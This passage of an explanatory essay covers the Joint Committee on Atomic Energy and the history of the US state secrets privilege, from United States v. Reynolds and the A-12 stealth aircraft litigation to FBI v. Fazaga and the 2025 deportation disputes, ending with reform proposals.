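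Nieburg's article also credited the committee with saving the *Nautilus* from hostile admirals. A speaker quoted in the Congressional Record (1965) made a similar but weaker claim, that Congress had pushed nuclear propulsion harder than the Navy had in the early days. This probably overstates the Navy's resistance. By 1954, before any nuclear submarine had gone to sea, the Navy's senior officers had embraced an ambitious program to build them. But the committee did get the Navy to build more of them and to build them sooner.

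The members could see for themselves that the submarines worked. They had more trouble judging whether the Navy needed so many, or whether the money would be better spent elsewhere, because they relied heavily on Rickover, who wanted more. In April 1959 the committee held a hearing aboard the submarine *Skipjack* at sea. Four days later it held another to present Rickover with a gold medal, as *Testimony on Skipjack and Gold Medal Award to Rickover* (1959) records.

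### The dispute with Lewis Strauss

Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, was also President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy. He withheld some information from the Joint Committee because, he said, his advice to the president had to stay confidential. Anderson, who chaired the committee in 1955 and 1956, led the opposition to Strauss. Strauss turned down another term in 1958.

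The Senate members of the committee held the hearings on his successor, John McCone. They agreed to confirm him only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how the commission should run. McCone later supported the committee's programs even where they conflicted with the president's budget.

The committee had won this dispute over secrecy by using its power over an appointment. That approach worked while its members agreed. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, a later chair of the commission, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval, and the committee was too divided to stop her.

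### The case against the committee

Green and Rosenthal considered the joint committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress, and they saw a "positive sense of mission" as its essence. Its members wanted more atomic energy and pushed for it. They sometimes forced projects on a reluctant executive branch and ignored the limits in the president's budget. When they questioned the commission, it was often for moving too slowly. For most of the committee's history, a member who doubted the whole enterprise would have been unusual, so few people with access to the secrets had any reason to look for arguments against it.

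The roles of the committee and the commission also became hard to distinguish. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that the understanding of which decisions belonged to which body was only "shadowy and blurred." Green and Rosenthal found that the two bodies negotiated many important policies in private, and that the rest of Congress usually received a finished proposal with no alternatives. Power Magazine, a trade publication, has called the result an "atomic autocracy."

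The committee also kept its secrets from other legislators. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He also sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, and the military refused to tell his subcommittee where it had placed such weapons overseas. Symington had to join the joint committee in 1971 to find out. He said he was shocked by how close it was to the agencies it oversaw, and by Rickover's influence over it. The government did not disclose the current size of the nuclear arsenal to the public until May 2010, more than sixty years after McMahon had raised the question in Detroit.

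### Abolition and the defenders' reply

During the 1970s, more legislators came to doubt that nuclear power deserved special promotion. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies in 1974, and other committees began to take over parts of the joint committee's work. In 1976, the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." The House's Democratic majority stripped the committee of its main powers in January 1977. Later that year, Congress repealed the chapter of law that had created it. OpenJurist dates the repeal to September 20, but the Congressional Research Service gives August 5.

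The committee's defenders argue that no later committee has known its subject as well. Price and Chet Holifield joined in 1946 and were both still serving in 1974. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so few left. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The defenders are probably right about the members' expertise, but members gained it through decades of work with the people who built the weapons and reactors, and that closeness made them less likely to question what those people wanted.

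The repeal law, published by GovInfo, requires the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees that oversee them "fully and currently informed," the same standard that had applied to the joint committee. Congress also used those words for the intelligence committees it created in the 1970s. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the words still had the same force. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel some executive decisions during the waiting periods without passing a new law.

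## United States v. Reynolds and the accident report

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to learn about secret nuclear technology, but judges had no comparable right to see secret evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must sometimes let the government withhold a document they have not read. The case concerned an Air Force report on a plane crash, and it is still the foundation of the state secrets privilege. Almost fifty years later, the daughter of a man killed in the crash bought a copy of the report online and found no description of any secret equipment in it.

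### The crash and the lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment when one of its engines caught fire. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, and nine of the thirteen people aboard died. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the dead were six crew members and three civilian observers, but the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher counts five crew members and four civilians.

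Elizabeth Palya, Phyllis Brauner and Patricia Reynolds, the widows of three civilian engineers, sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the government for negligence much as they would sue a private person. To win, they had to show that the Air Force had been careless, but the Air Force held most of the evidence. They asked for its official accident report and the statements that the three surviving crew members had given investigators.

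The government at first refused to hand over the accident report because Air Force regulations kept such reports private. William Kirkpatrick, the federal trial judge, ordered it to produce the documents. The secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, wrote to Kirkpatrick that releasing the report would not be in the public interest. Finletter filed a formal claim of privilege, on the ground that the flight had been a secret mission, only after Kirkpatrick agreed to rehear the matter.

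In his claim, Finletter described the flight and its confidential equipment and objected to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance." The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, added a sworn statement that the service could not provide the material "without seriously hampering national security," flying safety and the development of secret equipment. Harmon also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members at the government's expense. The men could reread their earlier statements to refresh their memories but could not testify about anything classified.

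Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could decide whether they contained anything privileged. The government refused. Federal procedure allows a judge to treat the disputed facts as proven after such a refusal, so Kirkpatrick took the Air Force's negligence as established. After a hearing on damages, he awarded the widows a total of $225,000, according to *Herring v. United States*, a 2006 Department of Justice brief in a later lawsuit about the same crash.

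The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the award in 1951. Fisher's testimony to a Senate committee, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* (2008), quotes at length from Judge Albert Maris's opinion. Maris explained that the government can protect an informer's identity in a criminal case by dropping the charges. He thought the Tort Claims Act gave it a similar choice in a negligence case, between producing the evidence and risking defeat. In his view, accepting Finletter's word as final would "abdicate the judicial function" and could easily lead to withholding records because they embarrassed officials. Maris also saw no reason to trust a judge less than a department head, and said officials could privately give a judge any background needed to understand why a document was sensitive.

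Kirkpatrick and Maris both allowed the government to withhold the accident report from everyone, including the judge, if it paid $225,000, a small sum if the report really contained military secrets.

### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three on March 9, 1953. The government had argued mainly that department heads could withhold any document from the courts if they thought the public interest required it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the majority, declined to decide that question. He reasoned more narrowly that the rules for exchanging evidence cover only material that is "not privileged," and that the law of evidence already recognized a privilege for military secrets.

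Vinson acknowledged that American courts had little experience with this privilege, but he drew five rules from the earlier cases:

1. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The head of the department in control of the matter must make a formal claim, "after actual personal consideration by that officer."
3. The court itself must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. It must find a "reasonable danger that compulsion of the evidence will expose military matters" that should stay secret for the sake of national security.
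4. The other side's need for the evidence determines how far the court should probe. A judge should not lightly accept a claim when the need is strong, but a formal claim can be enough when the need is doubtful.
5. If the court is ultimately satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege.

A judge who finds a reasonable danger should accept the claim without insisting on reading the evidence, even alone in chambers. Vinson borrowed this approach from the right against self-incrimination. When a witness refuses to answer a question on that ground, the judge cannot demand to hear the answer first, since that would destroy the protection. The judge instead decides from the question and the setting whether an answer could be dangerous.

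Under the fourth and fifth rules, a plaintiff's need for the evidence affects how carefully the judge checks for a secret, but the judge never weighs that need against the secret. A widow with no other witnesses could ask the judge to press the Air Force harder, and perhaps to read the report. If the judge then found a real military secret in it, the widow would lose that evidence, however much she needed it.

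Vinson offered little argument for making the privilege absolute. He cited an 1875 case in which the Court had refused to enforce a contract for spying during the Civil War because the contract was secret. He also rejected the comparison with criminal trials, where a government that chooses to prosecute someone has a duty to see justice done and so cannot fairly hide evidence that might help the defense. In *Reynolds* the government was the defendant, and it could be sued only on the terms Congress had set. In Vinson's view, those terms did not include losing a case for withholding privileged material.

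The standard of proof is also less exact than it looks. Vinson stated the test as a "reasonable danger" but applied it as a "reasonable possibility that military secrets were involved," which is easier to show. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) write in a summary for students in *American Constitutionalism* that the Court wanted judges to read the privilege narrowly and to treat claims of it with deference. These aims conflict whenever a judge doubts a claim but cannot disprove it.

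### Why the Court did not read the report

The majority upheld Finletter's claim based on the circumstances. The country was urgently preparing its defenses, the last war had shown the importance of air power, and new electronic devices were making air power more effective. Because the plane had gone up to test such devices, the majority found a reasonable danger that the accident report would refer to them.

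The majority also thought the widows had little need for the report, because they had not accepted the offer to question the surviving crew. It saw nothing to suggest that the secret equipment had caused the crash, so it reasoned that the crew should have been able to explain what went wrong without discussing the equipment.

Fisher objects that investigators write an accident report to establish why a plane crashed, so they had no reason to describe the electronics if the electronics had nothing to do with the crash. A defender of the Court could answer that investigators also record what a plane was carrying and why it was flying, so the report would probably mention the electronics at least in passing. But officials could have blacked out a passing reference and released the rest, a possibility Vinson did not discuss.

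The politics of the time probably made the justices more cautious. Fisher notes that the case moved through the courts while the government was prosecuting Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. They were executed three months after the Supreme Court's decision in Reynolds. Still, Kirkpatrick and Maris had insisted during the same years that a judge read the report. Justices Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson dissented, substantially for the reasons Maris had given.

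The case went back to Kirkpatrick's court, where the widows apparently questioned the surviving crew members and then settled for $170,000, about 75 percent of the original award. The Department of Justice later pointed out that they could have continued the case. If the crew's testimony had failed to explain the crash, the widows could have shown a stronger need for the report, and the judge might then have examined the government's claim more closely. That is a fair reading of the test, but the widows' decision to settle is understandable. They had been in litigation for more than three years, and the Supreme Court had just reversed the same judge for penalizing the government's refusal to show him the report.

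### What the report contained

Albert Palya's daughter, Judith Loether, was seven weeks old when he died. Barry Siegel's Los Angeles Times article *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* (2004) describes how she found the accident report. In February 2000 she typed "B29 + accident" into a search engine and reached the website of a man who sold copies of old Air Force accident reports. For $63 she received 220 pages and 15 photographs. She had hoped to learn about her father's secret work and was disappointed to find almost nothing about it.

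The accident report became public in 1996, when the Air Force changed its rules to give the public access to all its accident reports through 1955. Fisher places its declassification in the 1990s, but according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing B-29 Superfortress 45-21866, Wednesday 6 October 1948*, the Air Force withheld it until 2000, which is the year Loether found it. Before that, the Brauner family had twice requested information about the crash under the Freedom of Information Act and received blacked-out documents.

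The Air Force had already lowered the report's classification from "secret" to "restricted" on September 14, 1950, after a routine review. This is according to Roll, Gheibi and colleagues in *Brief for Professor Barry Siegel as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in a 2021 Supreme Court case about surveillance. The "restricted" marking meant that the document was for official use only, to protect administrative privacy, and was unrelated to Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

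One week after this change, Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the report. Nobody told him, the appeals court or the Supreme Court about the change. It does not prove that Finletter lied, because he had probably already signed his claim, since Kirkpatrick seems to have held the rehearing in August. But government lawyers went on defending the claim for more than two years after the Air Force had stopped treating the report as a danger to national security. Wilson Brown, the lawyer who later represented the families, came to believe that nobody had told the solicitor general, who represents the government before the Supreme Court.

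The investigators had found many mistakes. Mechanics had not installed heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires in B-29s, and had not followed technical orders about them. During the emergency, someone shut down an engine that was working. The plane could not maintain its speed, and there was "confusion" among the crew. Nobody had briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. Eugene Mechler, an engineer who survived, wrote to Loether that he had not known where the escape hatch was.

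This was strong evidence of negligence, but *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B 29 crash*, an online encyclopedia article, notes that the investigators could not positively determine the cause of the fire. They thought that breaks in part of the exhaust system had probably started it and that the failure to follow the technical orders might have made it worse. At trial, the government could have disputed how much the missing heat shields mattered.

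The investigators did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the released records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without detail. Loether found a reference to the gear's removal from the crash site. The report also named the unit running the project, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and recorded that the work required a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

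The investigators recommended, among other things, that the Air Force not send copies of accident reports to civilian agencies. This fits the reason the government first gave Kirkpatrick, before anyone had mentioned a secret mission. The Air Force wanted to keep all its accident reports private, partly so that witnesses would speak freely to investigators. That was a respectable aim, and in 1984 the Supreme Court recognized a privilege that protects it. But it had nothing to do with military secrets, since it would apply equally to a crash with no secret equipment aboard.

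### Herring v. United States

In 2003, Patricia Reynolds, by then Patricia Herring, and the children of the other two widows challenged the old settlement by asking the Supreme Court for a writ of error coram nobis, a rare order by which a court corrects a factual error in its own earlier proceedings. They wanted the $55,000 difference between the original award and the settlement, plus interest, a total they estimated at $1.14 million.

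Solicitor General Theodore Olson opposed the families' request, arguing that the government had never said the report contained military secrets, only that it was legitimately concerned about what disclosure might reveal. The Court denied the request in one sentence.

The families then sued in federal trial court to set aside the settlement for "fraud upon the court." Judge Legrome Davis dismissed the suit in 2004, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Ruggero Aldisert wrote that the families had to show, with "clear, unequivocal and convincing" proof, an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was directed at the court itself and in fact deceived it. Courts apply such a strict standard because people need to be able to rely on final judgments, and this one was half a century old.

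Finletter and Harmon had made their statements under oath, so Aldisert treated the families' accusation as one of perjury. A statement is not perjury if it has a literal interpretation that is true. The case therefore depended on what "its" referred to in Finletter's objection to disclosing "information concerning its operation or performance."

The families read "its" as referring to the secret electronic equipment. Finletter's claim would then have been false, since the report did not describe how that equipment worked. The government took the word to mean the airplane, and on that reading the claim was accurate because the report discussed the B-29's engines at length. Aldisert found the government's reading more natural, because an airplane has a mission and a piece of equipment does not. He also found that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence the same way in 1952, when they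 inserted "the airplane's" after "its" in their Supreme Court brief.

This was enough to end the case. Aldisert did not decide whether the squadron's name or the altitude requirement had been sensitive. In a footnote, he wrote that a court would have to give the government some deference on that question, because it is nearly impossible to know which minor details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. In May 2006, the Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal. Because the courts had dismissed the suit at its first stage, no judge heard evidence about what Finletter and Harmon had read or believed.

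### Was the Supreme Court misled?

Fisher told the Senate committee that the Court "was misled by the executive branch and allowed itself to be misled." It was already public that the plane carried secret equipment, since newspapers had reported it the day after the crash. The important question was whether the accident report described that equipment, and Fisher argues that the government repeatedly blurred the two issues. The government's 1952 brief asserted the privilege "to the extent that the report reveals" military secrets about the plane's structure or performance, or about secret improvements to it, but Fisher maintains that the report revealed no such secrets.

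The government cites the same sentence in its own defense, as evidence that it had openly claimed secrecy for the B-29 itself as well as for the electronics. Davis, the trial judge in the later case, agreed that details of the plane's mechanical faults and the Air Force's remedies could have damaged national security "in the hands of the wrong party."

Siegel's lawyers reply that the B-29 was hardly a secret. In November 1947 the commanding general of the Air Force had said publicly that the Soviet Union had acquired two of the bombers in 1944 and had its own version. This weakens the government's case but doesn't defeat it, because a country that had copied the bomber might be especially interested in how the Americans were fixing its engines.

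The government also argued that details in the report could have led a spy to Project Banshee. The flight was part of this project, which aimed to build a pilotless guided weapon. The Los Angeles Times points out that the military had already shown off remote-controlled planes. In January 1947, the military flew one over Washington with reporters aboard, who were told that remote-controlled bombers would become a major weapon. The general idea was already public, although the design of this system presumably was not.

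The Third Circuit was probably right that the families could not prove fraud. Finletter's sentence can be read as a truthful claim about the airplane, and nobody has produced evidence of what he intended. The government devoted only a few pages of its 1952 brief to military secrets, which also makes it unlikely that officials planned a deception to establish a new privilege.

But the reading that clears Finletter does not support the Supreme Court's decision. Vinson upheld the claim because the report might reveal the secret electronic equipment, and he did not mention secrets about the engines. If the claim covered the workings of the plane, the offer to let the crew testify was also much less useful than Vinson assumed, because the crash began with an engine fire and the crew could not discuss classified matters. The Department of Justice answers that it knows of no sign that B-29 engine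 fires were classified at the time. If they were not, the government could have released at least some of what the investigators wrote about this fire.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this should affect the privilege today. Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the true facts of *Reynolds* were irrelevant, because courts often decide cases on facts that later prove wrong and the legal rule survives. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, thought the facts mattered because the Court had used them to show that the government could be trusted. Martin is right that the error does not invalidate the rule, but it is a serious problem for this rule in particular. The Court was deciding how far a judge could rely on officials' descriptions of a document, and the description it relied on gave the wrong impression.

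### Judging a technology from an affidavit

Finletter was right that the plane was carrying secret equipment, and the Air Force had good reason to protect it. But Kirkpatrick needed to know whether the accident report would reveal anything about that equipment, and a sworn statement about how sensitive a program is does not establish that. A judge does not need to understand the equipment to ask officials which passages are secret and why they could not remove those passages and release the rest.

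A judge can also ask who has read the document and how it is classified now. Vinson based his rule about personal consideration partly on a 1942 British decision. He quoted it in a footnote, including its requirement that the minister making the claim should have "seen and considered the contents of the documents." He did not record whether Finletter had read the accident report. An up-to-date answer about the report's classification would have shown that it was only "restricted," which alone would have justified more questions.

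Siegel's lawyers want courts to presume that a judge will read the disputed evidence in private. They say they know of no case in which politically sensitive information leaked from the courts, whereas leaks from the executive branch are common. Congress has already told judges to examine classified material in some surveillance and criminal cases. Fisher adds that a judge who has seen only officials' assertions cannot independently detect an arbitrary claim, although the Court insisted that control over evidence could not depend on "the caprice of executive officers."

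Kirkpatrick could have settled the question about the electronics within a day by reading the report, but he could not have learned from it whether a squadron's name or an engine repair could help the Soviet Union. A judge is ill-equipped to make that prediction, and the officials who could explain it worked for the government, which was the defendant. An independent engineer with a security clearance could have told him which details were already public and which would be useful to an adversary. The Supreme Court's test allows such help but does not require it.

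Kirkpatrick's original order let the Air Force keep its secret but made the government compensate the widows for the loss of evidence, so it did not depend on technical judgment. Under the Supreme Court's rule, the person suing bears that loss. This gives officials a reason to claim the privilege even when a secret is minor or doubtful, and the government has since used it to end whole lawsuits as well as to withhold documents. The Court objected that Congress had never agreed to pay on Kirkpatrick's terms. Congress could agree to them by passing a law that lets judges compensate people who lose evidence to a valid claim of secrecy.

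## The A-12 stealth aircraft and the state secrets privilege since Reynolds

The widows in *United States v. Reynolds* settled their lawsuit without seeing the Air Force's accident report. By contrast, after McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics sued the Navy in 1991 for canceling their A-12 stealth aircraft, the government let ten members of their legal team study secrets of two other stealth aircraft. But the companies could not get a court to decide whether the government shared the blame for the A-12's failure, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that no court could safely decide it.

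### The contract and its cancellation

A stealth aircraft's shape and materials make it hard for radar to detect. The Navy wanted one that could fly from aircraft carriers, and in January 1988 it hired the two companies to develop the A-12 and build the first eight. According to a 1999 appeals court opinion published by Justia, the contract had a target price of about $4.38 billion and a ceiling of about $4.78 billion, and the Navy was to pay in installments over five years.

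By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule and spending $120 million to $150 million a month, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), published by FindLaw. The companies told the Navy that finishing the work would cost far more than the contract price. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would switch to reimbursing their costs, but the Defense Department had lost faith in the project. On January 7, 1991, the Navy's contracting officer, Rear Admiral William Morris, terminated the contract for default, meaning the companies had failed to do what they promised.

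When the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it normally pays the contractor's costs plus a reasonable profit on the work done. If it ends the contract because the contractor defaulted, the contractor may owe money back. The companies had spent $3.88 billion on the A-12 by then, and the Navy had paid them $2.68 billion. Within weeks the Navy demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it had never accepted.

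### A defense that depended on secrets

Courts had held that the government must not withhold "superior knowledge" from a contractor or mislead the contractor about it. Superior knowledge is information vital to the job that the contractor could not easily discover. The companies argued that the government had such knowledge from two Air Force stealth aircraft, the F-117A and the B-2, and that its failure to share it excused their delays.

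Hasik (2014), in the Atlantic Council commentary *Is Fixed-Price Foolish?*, gives a less flattering account of both the companies and the government. In his account, the companies had only vague ideas about how to build a stealth bomber and hoped to get the technology from the Air Force, which saw the Navy as a rival and declined to cooperate. The companies had no other plan. If that is right, the government did withhold useful knowledge, but the companies had also signed a fixed-price contract without knowing how they would fulfill it.

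To prove their defense, the companies had to find out what the Air Force knew. The government gave ten people on their side access to the two aircraft programs, including four who could see even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993 Michael Donley, the acting secretary of the Air Force, claimed the state secrets privilege over stealth information that this access did not cover.

The same month, a former Navy official answered questions from both sides at a deposition and revealed military secrets that neither legal team was authorized to know. The unclassified transcript circulated widely and was quoted in public court filings, and security officials took a month to notice. Another deposition in July revealed more secrets.

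Merrill McPeak, the acting secretary of the Air Force, warned the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, that even innocuous questions had become too risky, and the court stopped the inquiry. It later found that each side had enough evidence to argue persuasively about superior knowledge, but that the privilege hid so many potentially decisive facts that any ruling "would be a sham."

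The government could now accuse the companies of default while secrecy kept them from presenting their excuse. In 1996 the trial court treated the cancellation as one for the government's convenience and awarded the companies $1.2 billion, but the appeals court, the Federal Circuit, reversed the award. By 2009 the Federal Circuit had upheld the default and accepted that nobody could litigate the excuse, so the companies faced repaying the $1.35 billion.

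### The Supreme Court's ruling and who gained from it

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, agreed that no court could safely judge the superior-knowledge defense. But he thought it unrealistic to block the defense and let the government's claim proceed, because a court must consider both to decide whether either side owes money. Courts would therefore grant neither side relief and would leave them "where they stood when they knocked on the courthouse door."

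He meant that whoever had the money and property at that moment would keep them, regardless of the Navy's declaration of default. The companies kept the $1.35 billion and could not collect the $1.2 billion. Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity." The table shows what each outcome would have cost, excluding interest and legal fees.

| Outcome | Companies' loss | Navy's spending |
|---|---|---|
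| Default upheld, companies repay $1.35 billion | $2.55 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Termination for convenience, with the 1996 award | About zero | $3.88 billion |
| Supreme Court ruling, 2011 | $1.20 billion | $2.68 billion |
| Settlement, 2014 | $1.60 billion | $2.28 billion |

The ruling left the companies about halfway between recovering all their costs and losing completely. *Supremely Unsatisfying*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called it good news for them, which is fair because they had been losing when they reached the Supreme Court.

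In general, the rule favors whichever side holds the disputed money when the lawsuit begins. A contractor can keep large early payments it has received, but it bears the loss if it has spent its own money and is waiting for reimbursement. Scalia suggested that companies and agencies could negotiate the timing of payments with this in mind. A large defense contractor can probably do that, but a small company with one government customer has less bargaining power.

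The rule also gives the government a reason to hesitate before invoking the privilege, because it may have to give up its own claim. The Department of Justice had argued that proper use of the privilege should not be penalized, and feared that contractors would invent superior-knowledge defenses to provoke the government into invoking secrecy. Scalia replied that a contractor must first produce enough evidence to make the defense plausible, and that companies hoping for the next large contract have good reason not to invent one. But the rule deters the government only when it is trying to recover money. When the government is the defendant, as it was against the widows in *Reynolds*, it wins if the money stays where it is.

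The Court left open whether the government has any duty to share superior knowledge that is highly classified. If it has no such duty, a future contractor in the same position would have no valid defense, and the government could enforce its claim.

The A-12 dispute ended in January 2014 with a settlement worth $400 million to the government, according to Hasik. The Navy had spent more than $2 billion without receiving any A-12s. Boeing, which had acquired McDonnell Douglas, agreed to give the Navy three EA-18G Growler electronic jamming aircraft, and General Dynamics agreed to discount a ship. This arrangement was unusual enough that Congress had to approve it in the annual defense authorization act. No court determined how much of the failure was due to the government's silence.

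### What a claim of secrecy does to a lawsuit

A successful claim of privilege may do no more than remove a piece of evidence. In *Reynolds*, the government could withhold the accident report, but the widows could have continued their suit without it. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a similar 1979 case in which an inventor sued the government for infringing his patent on a device for encoding messages. An appeals court kept the relevant documents from him. An inventor in such a case can continue with other evidence, if there is any.

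Under the Totten rule, a court dismisses the whole suit because its subject is secret, even if the plaintiff has strong evidence such as a signed contract. The rule is named for *Totten v. United States*, the Civil War espionage case that Chief Justice Vinson cited in *Reynolds*. The estate of a Union spy sued for unpaid wages, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because the spy and the government had both understood that the work would stay secret. In 2005 the Court applied the same rule to people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

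Secrecy can also prevent a court from hearing a defense, and the outcome then depends on whose defense it is. In the A-12 case, the Court could not hear the companies' defense, so it refused to grant relief to either side. When the government says that it cannot defend itself without revealing secrets, courts have often dismissed the suit against it.

These categories overlap in practice. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men alleged that the CIA had secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them. They sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly planning the flights. The government was not a defendant, but it intervened to claim the privilege. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the suit by six votes to five, so Jeppesen never had to present a defense of the kind that secrecy had denied Boeing in the A-12 case.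 The majority began with *Reynolds*, which concerns individual pieces of evidence, rather than the Totten rule. It concluded that any attempt to try the case would create an unjustifiable risk of exposing secrets, so the men lost their entire case, as the Civil War spy's estate had.

The *Jeppesen* judges did insist that a classification marking does not prove that information is privileged. *The State Secrets Privilege*, an earlier Congressional Research Service report (Garvey and Liu 2011), quotes the opinion as saying that treating classification as conclusive "would trivialize the court's role." A court must therefore make its own judgment about harm, even if it usually agrees with the officials.

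The Supreme Court made that judgment less independent in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison, widely reported to have been in Poland. As Elsea and Liu summarize the holding, if the government has never officially confirmed or denied information, a court may not declare it unprivileged on the ground that it appears to be public already. The Court reasoned that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could damage trust with foreign intelligence services. This reasoning has some merit, because an official admission can cause diplomatic trouble that a newspaper report does not. But the holding also means that widely reported facts can be unavailable to a judge.

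### FBI v. Fazaga, 2011 to 2026

The day after *Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*, which was still before a trial judge in the fall of 2026. In 2006 and 2007, Craig Monteilh, a fitness instructor posing as a convert to Islam, worked as an FBI informant in Southern California mosques. According to CBS News, the operation fell apart when he began talking about violence and community members reported him to law enforcement. Three Muslim men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had targeted people solely because of their religion.

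The FBI said publicly that the operation had focused on fewer than 25 people and aimed to prevent terrorism. Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over whom the FBI had investigated, why, and how. Judge Cormac Carney read classified declarations explaining the likely harm from disclosure and dismissed most of the suit in 2012. According to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its 2025 request for Supreme Court review, the government had asked him to apply the privilege only to the claims about religion, but he also dismissed a constitutional claim about searches.

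The Ninth Circuit revived much of the case, holding that a procedure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 replaced the privilege. Under that procedure, judges privately review secret surveillance material to decide whether the surveillance was legal. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that holding in 2022 and sent the case back.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege, but held that a judge could not dismiss the religion claims merely because the secrets were relevant to a defense. The judge would have to examine the secret information in private and decide whether it gave the government a valid defense.

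The Justice Department argued that privileged evidence must be removed from the case, so a judge cannot use it to decide who should win. It also cited the warning in *Reynolds* against making officials show a document even to a judge alone. Those arguments fit the Supreme Court's precedents fairly well, but the department's approach lets the government end a lawsuit by pointing to a secret defense without any judge deciding whether that defense is valid.

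Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reported that in 2025 Monteilh took back his account of religious targeting and said he had orchestrated the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI. On April 6, 2026, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision and ordered the trial court to reconsider the case in light of "recent factual developments" and the government's motion to dismiss. The Court did not decide whether the Ninth Circuit's legal rule was right, but that rule no longer binds other judges.

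David Carter, the trial judge who now has the case, met Monteilh privately on September 28, 2026, to resolve any state secrets problems before Monteilh testified. Monteilh said he had worried about breaking a nondisclosure agreement but had since learned that it was unenforceable, according to *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026). The next day, Carter asked him to search his records for the notes he had written for the FBI so that the judge could compare them with the government's copies. Carter did not want to proceed without a complete record and set another hearing for October 6, *Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the government had recently given them video of Monteilh inside mosques.

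This kind of fact-finding usually happens early in a lawsuit, but here it came fifteen years after the men sued. The delay has probably hurt both sides. Without access to the FBI's records, the plaintiffs built their case around one informant, who has now contradicted himself. If the FBI's account is true, the bureau has been unable to prove it in public all that time.

### The deportation cases of 2025

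In 2025 the government also claimed the privilege in disputes that had little to do with technology or spying. In March it flew Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador while Judge James Boasberg, in Washington, was trying to stop their removal. When Boasberg asked for details of the flights to find out whether officials had disobeyed him, the government said the details were state secrets.

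Judge Paula Xinis, in Maryland, was hearing the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported to El Salvador that month despite an immigration judge's order not to send him there. Xinis had ordered officials to facilitate his return and to disclose what they were doing to comply. They claimed the state secrets privilege over some of that information. In May she found that their explanation was inadequate because it lacked the detail she needed to assess the claim. The government brought Abrego Garcia back in June to face criminal charges.

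Xinis could reach that conclusion without expert knowledge because the question was whether officials had explained how disclosure would cause harm. A judge can decide that whether the claim concerns diplomacy or radar. It is much harder to decide whether a detailed explanation is correct, especially when it concerns a technology the judge has never studied.

### Reform proposals and judges' technical knowledge

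The Justice Department adopted its own safeguards in September 2009. Under a policy issued by Holder, a review committee must examine any agency's request to use the privilege, and the attorney general must personally approve it. Garvey and Liu list the purposes for which the department promised not to defend a claim, including hiding lawbreaking or administrative error and avoiding embarrassment. The policy also requires a risk of "significant harm," which sounds stricter than the "reasonable danger" in *Reynolds*. These rules may stop some weak claims before they reach a judge, but everyone who applies them works for the executive branch, and a person suing the government cannot enforce them.

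The State Secrets Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2008 and again in 2009, would have gone further. It would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence and let them involve lawyers with security clearances. Where possible, the government would have had to provide an unclassified substitute, such as a summary. If the government was the defendant and refused a court's order to provide one, the judge would have decided the disputed issue against it. This resembles Judge Kirkpatrick's original order in *Reynolds*, which let the Air Force keep its report but treated the government's negligence as established.

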